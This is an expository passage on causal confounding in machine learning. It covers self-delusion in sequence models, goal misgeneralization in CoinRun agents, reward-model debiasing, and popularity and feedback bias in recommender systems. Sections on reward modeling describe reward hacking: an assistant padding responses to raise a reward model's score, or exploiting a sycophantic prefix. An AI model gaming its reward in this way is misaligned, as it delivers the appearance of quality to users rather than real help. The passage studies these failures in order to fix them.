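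Self-delusion disappears when the observations reveal θ. If the boxes were made of glass, the model's choice could not add false information about their contents, and conditioning on the choice would give the same prediction as intervening on it. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical tasks.

Otherwise, training has to teach the model to ignore its own choices. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts, and an expert who knows θ then reveals the right action. The model learns to predict the expert's action from a history that contains its own actions. This scheme doesn't work with a fixed set of demonstrations. If the model opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, and another record that begins with box 2 may come from a case with a different θ. A larger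 dataset doesn't help, and the 2021 paper leaves the problem open.

### Language models that read their own words

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. In Ortega and colleagues' imagined conversation with a fast-food ordering system, the system states that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. People who write about a menu have usually read it, so their statements are evidence of what it contains, but the system's own statement is a guess and provides no such evidence.

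Suppose a user writes x1, the model writes x2 and the user writes x3. Let θ stand for whatever human writers know and the model does not. The correct probabilities for θ are proportional to

P(x3 | θ, x1, x2) P(x1 | θ) P(θ)

A model that treats all text alike multiplies this by P(x2 | θ, x1), as if a knowledgeable person had written x2. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its next round of training data would confirm its errors.

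Retraining can have the opposite effect if the new data include the outcomes of the model's actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small language-model-style network and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The network learned from experts who knew the full code and never needed a second attempt, so after guessing the last switches, it predicted that the padlock would open. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

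Retraining raised the network's success rate only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because it corrected the network's predictions but could not supply the code. Learning from experts first still helped, since a network trained only on random play opened the padlock in 0.05 percent of games.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that self-delusion may help explain why language models repeat and defend invented facts. In their example, a model guesses that someone named Maxwell wrote a paper, then treats its own guess as evidence. They also suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in training AI assistants, may reduce the problem because the model learns from the results of its own outputs. They did not test either idea on a full-scale language model.

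Recent results with language models as agents do not settle the question. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 99.6 percent of a selection of simulated robot tasks with carefully written instructions and no retraining. But such a model can see from images where the objects are and what its last action did, and self-delusion should matter least under those conditions.

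## Features that accompany reward during an agent's own training

An agent that learns by choosing its own actions avoids the confounding in other people's logs, but Deng and colleagues argue that it can still learn spurious correlations. The agent learns the effect of each action in the situations it meets, P(r | s, do(a)). But if two features of those situations always occur together, trying out actions cannot show which one the reward depends on.

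If every item that users click during a recommender's training has clickbait wording, the recommender may learn to choose items by their wording, and will then choose badly once clickbait wording and clicks no longer occur together.

### What exploration can separate

Suppose a news site chooses between two articles for each visitor, one that matches the visitor's interests and one that does not. During training, the matching article always has a clickbait headline and the other a plain one, because the publisher that covers this audience's favourite topics also writes sensational headlines. Visitors click the matching article with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.1. Even if the site showed articles at random for a year and measured both rates precisely, the difference could still be due to either the match with visitors' interests or the headline.

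| Article | Occurs in training | Click rate if only fit matters | Click rate if only the headline matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, clickbait headline | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other, plain headline | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fitting, plain headline | no | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Other, clickbait headline | no | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A policy that chooses by headline and one that chooses by the reader's interests make the same choices in training, so they earn the same reward. If clicks depend only on fit with the reader's interests and the site later switches to a publisher with the opposite habits, the headline policy will earn 0.1 clicks per visit and the interest policy 0.3. Training violates the positivity assumption, applied here to combinations of features instead of actions.

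A few exceptions in training make the answer identifiable, but the agent may still not learn it. Suppose the headlines are swapped in 1 percent of visits. A million visits would then contain 10,000 exceptions, and about 70 showings of each of the two new kinds of article would put the difference between their click rates at three standard errors. But a policy that follows headlines loses only 0.2 clicks per exception on average, which lowers its overall average from 0.300 to 0.298 clicks per visit. Training only for high average reward therefore gives the policy little incentive to change.

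### A hidden variable behind two features

The publisher is a hidden common cause of fit and wording. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, formalise this kind of case. At each step chance draws a hidden value c_t, which helps to determine every feature i of the next state:

s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i(· | s_t, a_t, c_t)

Unlike in the hospital logs, the hidden value here does not influence the agent's choice of action, and it affects the reward only through the state. An agent that sees the whole state can therefore estimate rewards without bias wherever it has data. Problems arise when the distribution of c changes and produces combinations of features that were absent from training. In Ding and colleagues' driving example, which is similar to the delivery robot example, a special event fills the streets with traffic at night.

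Ding and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case return over all distributions of the hidden variable c within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Older robust methods guard against small disturbances of any kind, so they are poorly suited to a large change in one hidden variable. Ding and colleagues prove that when the distribution of a two-valued c can shift by more than half, there are T-step tasks in which a policy from the older methods earns at least T/8 less than theirs in the worst case, however large the disturbances it allows for. Each step earns at most 1, so the gap is at least an eighth of the maximum return.

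Their practical algorithm cannot vary c, so it imitates the effect of varying it. It takes a recorded state and replaces the value of one feature with the value from another state, chosen to differ as much as possible in that feature and as little as possible in the rest. A learned model, trained with a penalty for every input it uses, predicts the next state and reward. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and altered cases.

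Ding and colleagues tested this on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. When the hidden variable changed, a standard algorithm averaged 40 percent of the reward it had earned in training, and only 8 percent in one task. The new method averaged 91 percent of that same reward, and did about as well as the standard algorithm when nothing changed. Several methods built to withstand random noise did worse than the standard algorithm after the change.

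All eight tasks describe the state with a short list of numbers, so a single feature such as brightness can be swapped on its own, but a camera image has no separate number for brightness. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that a swap can break a real causal link. The predicted rewards for altered states are extrapolations. If two features always vary together in training, the penalty pushes the model to use only one of them, but the data can't determine which one.

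### The coin and the wall

The best-known case involves no hidden cause that varies. It comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with new levels. The coin was at the far right of every level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version, in which the coin lies next to a wall and is the only source of reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the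 rewarded one.

They also looked at what the agent had learned. The agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. Over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned about the coin.

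In another test, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because colour and shape always appeared together in training and nothing indicated which one the designers intended.

Success rates in such tests need a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels that varied in almost everything except the coin's position, which was always at the right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still collected it in 59.13 percent of levels. But the baseline rate was 55.50 percent, because a character that runs past the coin often touches it by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only better avoidance of monsters and lava.

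In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within one corner region, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

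### How rare the exceptions can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training has too few distinguishing levels to rule out a wrong goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose at least C of the intended reward, where total reward lies between 0 and 1. The share of such levels is α in training and β in use. Real training finds only a policy whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can fall within that margin in training, yet lose more than βC in use. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, such a policy can lose no more than 0.01 in training and still lose more than 0.8 in use.

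The proposed remedy changes the mix of levels during training. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earns there. A second program, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the coin will therefore encounter more and more levels where the coin is not at the end. In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret loses at most ε under any mix of the available levels.

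Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three grid-world games. In ordinary training on a fixed mix, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10 percent of the mix in two games and about 1 percent in the third, so the 2 percent that sufficed in CoinRun does not hold for every game. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward in each, produced robust agents in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

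Outside a game, nobody knows the best possible reward, so the adversary has to estimate it from the best result so far. This estimate failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests and only the chests carry a reward. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, and the agent seldom did well enough by chance to reveal how much reward it was missing. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

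### Approval and what goes with it

A game can compute its own score, but a company that trains an AI assistant usually has to estimate what people want. It collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one a person preferred, and fits a reward model, a network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

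The assistant then trains to raise the reward model's score. In CoinRun, the researchers separated the coin from the wall, but here the assistant's own training can separate features that went together in the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that as an assistant changes, its responses move further from those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model must extrapolate. If longer responses were usually better in the comparisons, the assistant may learn to add words without adding anything useful, which researchers call reward hacking.

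In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how such correlations affect a reward model. They used responses with known scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. The model was trained on only the texts and the resulting preferences. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training pairs and tested the model on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

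| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would hardly register the problem, as accuracy on similar pairs falls by less than 2 points. Only pairs in which the qualities conflict show how people trade one against the other. If the differences in scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

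1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Conflicting pairs, in which one response is more truthful and the other more obedient, make up half of all pairs when the correlation ρ between the two qualities is 0, but only 14 percent when ρ is 0.9. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the shortage of conflicting pairs a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, since more data would eventually supply enough of them. Both qualities were visible in the text, whatever caused them to occur together, so the difficulty was that they too rarely varied separately.

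### Users who ask the questions and judge the answers

Preference data can also contain a hidden common cause in the strict sense. Many companies let users write the prompts and judge the responses, so an unrecorded trait can influence both the prompts and the judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical detail.

Suppose, for example, that half of an assistant's users are experts. Experts prefer a detailed answer to a simple one 90 percent of the time and other users 20 percent of the time, whatever the question. Experts write 80 percent of the technical questions and 20 percent of the everyday ones. In the log, people prefer the detailed answer for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76 percent of technical questions and 34 percent of everyday ones. If the company had assigned questions to users at random, both figures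 would have been 55 percent.

The 76 percent is a good forecast as long as the same people ask the same questions. It fails if a hospital gives the assistant to its patients, because they also ask technical questions but want a detailed answer only 20 percent of the time. Random assignment would remove the false effect of the question, but an average of 55 percent would be wrong for both groups.

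Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this kind of confounding with a two-part dataset. In one part, labellers wrote requests for assistance and judged helpfulness. In the other, labellers wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and judged harmlessness. To represent what each group would have preferred on the other group's prompts, they used synthetic labels from earlier research. They then varied how often the prompt type matched the labeller's aim in training, and tested three reward models on mismatched cases. The first received the aim as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each aim. The third added an adversary to this design, a network trained to infer the aim from the model's internal representation of the text, while the rest of the model was trained to prevent this.

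| Share of matching cases in training | Aim as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most when there were a few mismatched cases. When there were none, as in the original dataset, all three models did barely better than guessing. But the third model's accuracy on matching cases rose from 66.3 to 68.4 percent as the share of matching cases grew, so it would have appeared to improve on the usual test.

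These models had data on each labeller's aim, which real systems generally don't have. Once the confounder is recorded, the remaining problem is missing combinations, as on the news site. The experiment therefore shows how much those combinations matter, but not how well any of the three designs would handle an unrecorded trait.

### Reward models that try to ignore a feature

Some corrections change only the reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) pushes the model towards rewards that are statistically independent of a feature the designers name, such as length. The designers want a score that would stay the same if only the length changed. The paper points out that independence is necessary for this but does not guarantee it.

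Making scores independent of length may also remove too much. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers are seldom short. A judge who scored only completeness would therefore give long answers higher scores on average, and removing that difference would penalise completeness.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that designers cannot foresee every feature an assistant might exploit. Their method, CausalRM, does not require a list of these features. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first, with a penalty that limits how much information that part retains. An adversary is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and the reward model is trained to make those predictions fail.

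To test CausalRM on a known spurious feature, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of the preferred responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30 percent of each. They describe the phrase as sycophantic, although it does not express agreement with anything the user believes. Compared with training on unaltered data, training on the altered data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, to 59.2 percent, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points, to 70.6 percent. On other datasets, the falls were 5.8 and 1.1 points.

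It isn't obvious why this works. The phrase alone would identify the preferred response in 80 percent of the altered training pairs, which is better than any of these models managed from the content. A part of the representation meant to predict preferences should therefore keep the phrase, and nothing in the training data marks it as irrelevant. A competing method that limits information but does not split the representation lost only 4.0 points, so the limit on information probably accounts for much of the benefit. The phrase also had no hidden common cause with the preference, because the researchers added it according to which response people had already preferred.

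Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average score varied little with the length of a solution to a mathematics problem, whereas other models gave long solutions lower scores. This check has the weakness described above, because long and short solutions may differ in quality. The performance of language models trained on these rewards is a more direct sign of progress. On the familiar mathematics tests, their final answers were correct 74.0 percent of the time with CausalRM, 67.8 percent with an ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent with the best competitor.

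### What each remedy needs to know

Varying the training environments requires the least foresight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not have to specify which wrong goal their adversary should look for. But the range of environments must include cases where the features occur separately, or the adversary must be able to create them, and the reward must be right in those cases. A game's reward is automatically right, but a reward model's may not be, because its scores are least reliable for unusual responses. *CoinRun* describes an agent that continued to learn on levels with the coin in new places without receiving rewards there. This relaxes the need for correct rewards but still requires examples of the new levels in advance.

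Randomising a feature removes its link with every other cause of reward, including unknown ones. A news site could write two headlines for each article and choose one at random. To do this, it must suspect that the headline matters and be able to change it without changing the article. Similarly, randomly assigning prompts to users removes the link between users' traits and their prompts, even if the company doesn't know those traits.

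By randomising a suspected feature, designers may also find that it does affect approval. If users prefer answers that agree with them, adding agreement at random will raise approval. The correlation is then causal, and better causal inference will not remove it. The designers have to decide that approval is not quite what they want and find another measure, such as factual accuracy.

Paired examples go further by changing only one feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating two responses that differ in a single quality and asking the same user to choose, but they have not tested this. The method requires knowing which quality to vary and being able to vary it alone. *Beyond Reward Hacking* notes how hard it is to produce a half-length version of a response. A shortened answer will usually leave something out. Paired examples also do not correct for who is judging. If only experts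 see the technical questions, even perfectly matched pairs will show only how experts value detail.

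## Popularity, ignored features and feedback loops in recommender systems

Popularity is correlated with clicks in a recommender's log, much as the wall was correlated with the coin in CoinRun. Recommenders show popular items more often, and many people like to choose what others have chosen. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who watches an action film because it is popular. The recommender infers a preference for action films and offers her many more. It may correctly predict that she would watch the next hit but be wrong that she would enjoy an obscure action film.

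Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, draw these two influences as arrows from popularity, one to the items the system shows and one to clicks. This makes popularity a confounder, as in the catalogue example. The arrow to clicks represents conformity. Because of the arrow to exposure, popular items collect clicks just by being shown more often, and a model trained on those clicks will favour them even more. Zhang and colleagues remove the arrow to exposure during training, then choose how much to use conformity when recommending.

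### Adjusting for popularity

For a user u, an item i and a popularity level z, the back-door formula gives

P(click | do(u, i)) = Σ_z P(click | u, i, z) P(z)

Computing this sum for every user and item would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues assume that the click probability is proportional to a product:

f(u, i) × z^γ

Here f is a positive score for how well the item suits the user, z is the item's share of all clicks in the current period, and γ sets the strength of conformity. The sum equals f(u, i) times the average of z^γ. That average is the same for every item, so ranking items by f alone gives the same order. The model therefore includes popularity during training but leaves it out when recommending.

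Suppose γ is 0.25 and one film is 16 times as popular as another. The first film's greater popularity then doubles its chance of a click, because 16^0.25 = 2. If a user would click the popular film with probability 0.12 and the other with probability 0.10, removing the effect of popularity makes the ratio of their scores 0.06 to 0.10, so the less popular film ranks first.

The method needs each item's popularity to vary over time. If a film had the same popularity throughout the log, the model could not separate its appeal from the effect of its popularity. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided each log into ten periods and measured popularity in each. A version that used a single popularity value per item for the whole training log did far worse.

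They chose γ by trying values from 0.02 to 0.25 and tuning on held-out data, not by measuring conformity directly, so γ is best read as a setting that improves prediction. Their graph also has no arrow from an item's quality to its popularity. A film that wins a prize may become more popular and more appealing at the same time, and the method would probably attribute some of the new appeal to conformity.

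### Separating interest from conformity

Popularity does not influence everyone equally. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, compare a sports lover who buys a bicycle for its tyres and speed with an office worker who buys the same one because it sells well. Their method, DICE, gives each user and each item two lists of numbers, one for interest and one for conformity. It multiplies the user's and item's lists entry by entry to get two scores, and adds them:

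click score = interest score + conformity score

The log records clicks but not the reasons for them, and many pairs of interest and conformity scores add up to the same total. DICE narrows the possibilities by treating the click as a collider, a common effect of interest and conformity. Suppose a user clicks an obscure film and ignores a popular one. The obscure film must have the higher total, say 5 against 4. If its conformity score is lower, say 1 against 3, its interest score must be higher, in this case 4 against 1. A click on the popular film would not show that it interested the user more, because its higher conformity score could explain the click.

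DICE therefore learns interest only from cases where the user chose the less popular item. It learns conformity, and the total of interest and conformity, from all cases. Another term in the training objective pushes the numbers representing interest away from those representing conformity.

This reasoning assumes that the user saw both films. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*, warn that recommenders often treat items with no recorded response as dislikes, which can penalize unpopular items the user would have enjoyed. DICE also assumes that a more popular item always has the higher conformity score. Conformity can vary between users in strength but not in direction, so the method cannot represent someone who avoids popular items.

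The scores separated as Zheng and colleagues intended. On film ratings from MovieLens, a list based only on conformity shared more than half of its items with a list of the most popular films once the lists were longer than 40, while a list based only on interest shared almost none. But removing the task that trains conformity hardly changed the quality of the recommendations. The choice of comparison films mattered much more. Choosing them at random instead of for their difference in popularity lowered the share of users' test films that DICE put in its top 20 from 16.3 percent to 12.7 percent. An ordinary model reached 12.9 percent.

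### When popularity is worth keeping

DICE clearly beat the ordinary model in Zheng and colleagues' tests but only matched it in Zhang and colleagues'. The two groups counted different clicks as successes. Zheng and colleagues treated five-star ratings as clicks and sampled their test data so that popular films were less likely to appear in it. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on the period after its training data, when some items were again much more popular than others.

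The table gives results from the second kind of test for two short-video services (Kwai and Tencent) and a film review site (Douban). It shows what percentage of the items each user later chose were in the model's top 20.

| | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest most popular items, same for everyone | 0.74 | 3.98 | 3.60 |
| Ordinary model | 0.54 | 2.74 | 5.53 |
| DICE | 0.53 | 2.73 | 5.16 |
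| Popularity removed | 1.43 | 4.53 | 7.15 |
| Ordinary model with latest popularity added | 1.91 | 4.82 | 10.21 |
| Popularity removed in training, latest popularity added afterwards | 2.79 | 5.64 | 13.57 |

Removing popularity from training helped on all three services, adding the latest popularity to an ordinary model helped more, and doing both helped most. On Kwai and Douban, the ordinary model did worse than giving every user the same list of recently popular items.

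The two tests are biased in opposite directions. In the later period, the services were presumably still showing popular items more often, so a model could score well by predicting what the service would show. Zheng and colleagues' test penalises a model for recommending films that are popular because they are good. The researchers describe the test as equivalent to showing films at random, but the ratings still come from films that people chose to watch.

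How much a recommender should rely on popularity depends on why an item is popular and on the site's goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that popularity can reflect quality or a current trend. Conformity also produces extra clicks when a popular item is shown, so a site that aims only for clicks has no reason to ignore it. If the goal is for people to enjoy what they choose, the site has to separate quality from conformity, which requires other evidence, such as whether viewers finish a film.

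A site that keeps popularity should use the popularity it expects when the user sees the item. Zhang and colleagues forecast this by extending the latest change:

forecast = latest popularity + α (latest popularity − previous popularity)

α controls how far they expect the change to continue. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.06 and 0.10, the popular film should come first only if it is likely to stay at least 7.7 times as popular as the other. Li and colleagues give the example of pumpkins and Christmas trees, which have similar average popularity over time but peak at different holidays. A correction based on the average would treat them alike in December.

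### A feature the system used to use

A company records everything its recommender acts on, but Merkov and colleagues argue that a feature can still become a confounder if engineers drop it. This happens only if the system that produced the log used the feature, so a training procedure that worked on one log can fail on another.

The simulation has two features (x1 and x2, each with five possible values), ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples. Each model trains only on the previous day's log, and the system always makes a small share of its choices at random.

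| Day | Features behind that day's choices | Features in the model trained on that day's log | Is that model confounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (all choices random) | x1 | no |
| 1 | x1 | x1 and x2 | no |
| 2 | x1 and x2 | x1 | yes |
| 3 | x1 | x1 | no |
| 4 | x1 | x1 | no |

Click rates rise on Day 1 and again on Day 2. The engineers then decide that x2 is not worth the resources it requires and return to the procedure they used after Day 0. This time it gives wrong estimates, because the Day 2 log comes from a system that used x2. The click rate falls on Day 3, when the confounded model is in use, and recovers on Days 4 and 5.

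In a hypothetical example of how the estimates go wrong, half the visitors with the same value of x1 use phones and half use desktop computers. The device is x2, and the site can show a video or an article.

| Click rate | Phone | Desktop | All visitors | In the Day 2 log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Article | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.12 |

On Day 2 the site shows the video to phone users and the article to desktop users, apart from a few random choices that the last column leaves out. A model that ignores the device estimates a click rate of 0.12 for the article and 0.10 for the video, so on Day 3 the site shows everyone the article. The average click rate falls from 0.11 to 0.07. Showing everyone the video would have given a rate of 0.095.

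On Day 3, the device affects neither who sees the article nor who sees the few random showings of the video, so the next model gets both averages right and switches to the video. Without those random showings, the site might never make that switch.

### Shared logs and separate models

Waiting a day does not help if a system that uses x2 keeps adding to the log. This can happen in an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its system and compares the results. In another simulation by Merkov and colleagues, version A uses only x1, version B uses both features, and both train on the combined log. Version A stays confounded throughout the test.

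In the example with phones and desktops, A would switch between the video and the article every day. When A shows everyone the video, most showings of the article come from B, which gives it to desktop users, so the article looks better. When A shows everyone the article, most showings of the video come from B's phone users, so the video looks better. A's click rate alternates between 0.095 and 0.07 and averages 0.0825, while B's is 0.11. The company would measure the value of x2 as 0.0275 clicks per visit, although the difference would be only 0.015 if A trained on its own log. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

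Confounding can also arise when two teams divide the work. A shop that wants sales can multiply two predictions, the chance that a visitor clicks and the chance that a click leads to a purchase:

P(click | a, x″) × P(sale | a, click, x′)

If the teams choose different features, x″ and x′, the shop's recommendations depend on both sets, but each model omits some of the features that influenced its training log. Each model could be sensible by itself. The sales team also has a good statistical reason to use fewer features, because it can learn only from visitors who clicked.

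Merkov and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one part of a system decides whether to show a recommendation and another decides which one. They suggest fitting a single model with all the features, then using it to find the best policy among those the separate parts can carry out. For the site with the video and the article, this means estimating click rates by device and averaging them over all visitors, even if the final policy ignores the device. They admit that engineers dislike such solutions, because the company has to keep building the larger model it wanted to avoid.

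### Who made the choices in the log

Merkov and colleagues argue that methods for truly unobserved confounders do not apply to recommendation, because past recommendations always depend on recorded information. *PUID* takes the opposite view. In its main example, a user's salary, which the platform doesn't observe, influences both what the user clicks and how the user responds.

The two papers have different data in mind. Merkov and colleagues consider a company's own log, in which the action is a recommendation chosen by software. *PUID* uses public collections of ratings for coats, songs and short videos, where what counts as the action is whether a response exists. Users help to decide that. A well-paid user might look at more expensive coats and also like them more, and even a perfect record of the shop's software would not reveal the salary. (For the videos, the researcher simulated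 part of the selection by discarding responses from a more complete dataset.)

The answer can depend on how a company defines its action. An advertisement appears only if it wins an auction, and the result depends partly on market conditions that the advertiser may not see. Merkov and colleagues suggest treating the bid as the action, because the company's software set the bid from recorded information.

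Methods for hidden traits need assumptions in place of the missing data. *PUID* uses sensitivity bounds like those for the clinic, but sets a separate limit on the hidden influence for each user-item pair. It estimates this limit from how well recorded features predict which responses are observed. The paper argues that hidden traits can have less influence when this prediction is better, but its formula sets a higher limit in that case. It also assumes that the effects of hidden traits are proportional to those of recorded traits, which fits the formula but conflicts with the argument.

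The reported gains are small. On the coat data, the chance that the model ranked a coat the user liked above one the user disliked was 0.663 with ordinary weighting, 0.667 with one limit for everybody and 0.676 with individual limits.

*Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) adapts the front-door formula by replacing a sum over a huge catalogue with a sum over a sample of items. Its method outperformed the methods it was compared with on three real datasets, but it needs a mediator that plays the same role as the drug level in the clinic. Li and colleagues treat changing user preferences as hidden states and reconstruct them from the user's past behaviour and the behaviour of people in the user's social network. This requires those records to contain enough information to infer the hidden preferences.

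### Checks that wrong propensities pass

A researcher with only part of a company's log may not know which features the old system used. A common shortcut is to estimate each propensity from how often the system chose the action overall, ignoring the user. Jeunen and London (2023) show in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that the usual checks cannot detect when these estimates are wrong.

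In their example, one item appeals equally to everyone and earns an average reward of 0.7. A niche item earns 1 from a minority of users and 0 from the rest. Suppose the minority is 40 percent of users, and the old system gave each user the better item 90 percent of the time. Showing everyone the niche item would earn 0.4. In the log, the system showed it to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 percent of users, and 36 of those 42 were in the minority. Weighting with a propensity of 0.42 therefore gives

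0.36 × 1 / 0.42 = 0.86

The niche item appears better than the general one but is much worse. The correct propensity for the minority is 0.9, which gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4.

One standard check compares the propensities with the frequency of each action in the log. The two match because the researcher calculated the propensities from those frequencies. A second check is that the weights average 1. Here, 42 percent of cases have weight 1/0.42 and the rest have weight 0, so the average is exactly 1. Jeunen and London prove that the average is 1 for any policy under evaluation. The propensities also pass a third check, that every action has some chance of occurring.

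Their simulation with two million samples shows the same error. With these figures, the estimates rank the two items correctly only if the old system made the worse choice more than about 22 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the system's choices don't depend on the user, so the bias disappears. Many recommenders are designed to make the worse choice as rarely as possible, so a better recommender tends to produce a log that is more misleading to anyone who doesn't have the features it used.

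### Inferring hidden traits from many exposures

*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) tries to infer hidden traits from the pattern of exposures, using the fact that the same trait usually influences many choices. Suppose science-fiction fans watch each of ten films independently with probability 0.8, other users do so with probability 0.2, and fans are half of all users. If someone has watched exactly eight of the ten, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that they are a fan, even if no profile mentions science fiction.

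The method first fits a factor model, which explains who watched what by a few hidden traits for each user and film. From this it calculates â, an estimate of how likely the user was to watch each film. It then includes â in a model of the ratings, as a substitute for the hidden confounder:

rating = match between user and film + γ_u â + noise

The coefficient γ_u allows ratings to depend on the traits that affect which films a user watches. But the factor model cannot detect a cause that affects only one film, such as a friend's praise, which might make someone more likely both to watch that film and to enjoy it.

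Alexander D'Amour raised a more general objection in 2019. If one hidden trait and m exposures all have linear effects on an outcome, the log provides m covariances between the exposures and the outcome, but there are m + 1 unknown effects, one for each exposure and one for the trait. Each further exposure adds one equation and one unknown, so adding exposures never provides enough equations to determine the effects.

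D'Amour also pointed out that positivity fails if there are enough exposures to reveal the trait exactly. Anyone who watches all ten science-fiction films is probably a fan, so the log can't be used to estimate how the ten films together affect people who aren't fans.

These objections are strongest when the outcome depends on the whole set of exposures. A person's rating of a film may depend on having watched that film and very little on having watched others. If the other films have no effect, most of the unknown effects are zero, and the other films serve as proxies for the hidden trait, like the blood test in the clinic. D'Amour himself recommended proxies and sensitivity analysis. Assuming that other films have no effect is reasonable when the films are unrelated, but it fails for sequels, because watching the first film changes what people think of the second.

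### Recommenders that train on their own results

Chance differences between items can grow when a recommender trains on clicks that its own choices helped to produce. Suppose listeners click each of two songs 10 percent of the time it is shown. The system shows each song 100 times, and by chance the first gets 12 clicks and the second 8. It then gives the song with more clicks 80 percent of the next 1,000 places. On average, the first song gains 80 more clicks and the second 20, for totals of 92 and 28. The first song's share of clicks has grown from 60 to 77 percent, although listeners like the two equally.

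Dividing clicks by showings removes most of the difference, since 92/900 is 10.2 percent and 28/300 is 9.3 percent. The problem is that the system counts clicks without adjusting for exposure.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated such feedback loops in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They call the influence of past recommendations on a recommender's training data "algorithmic confounding". Past clicks can also be a common cause in the strict sense, because they affect what the system shows next and reflect tastes that affect what users click next.

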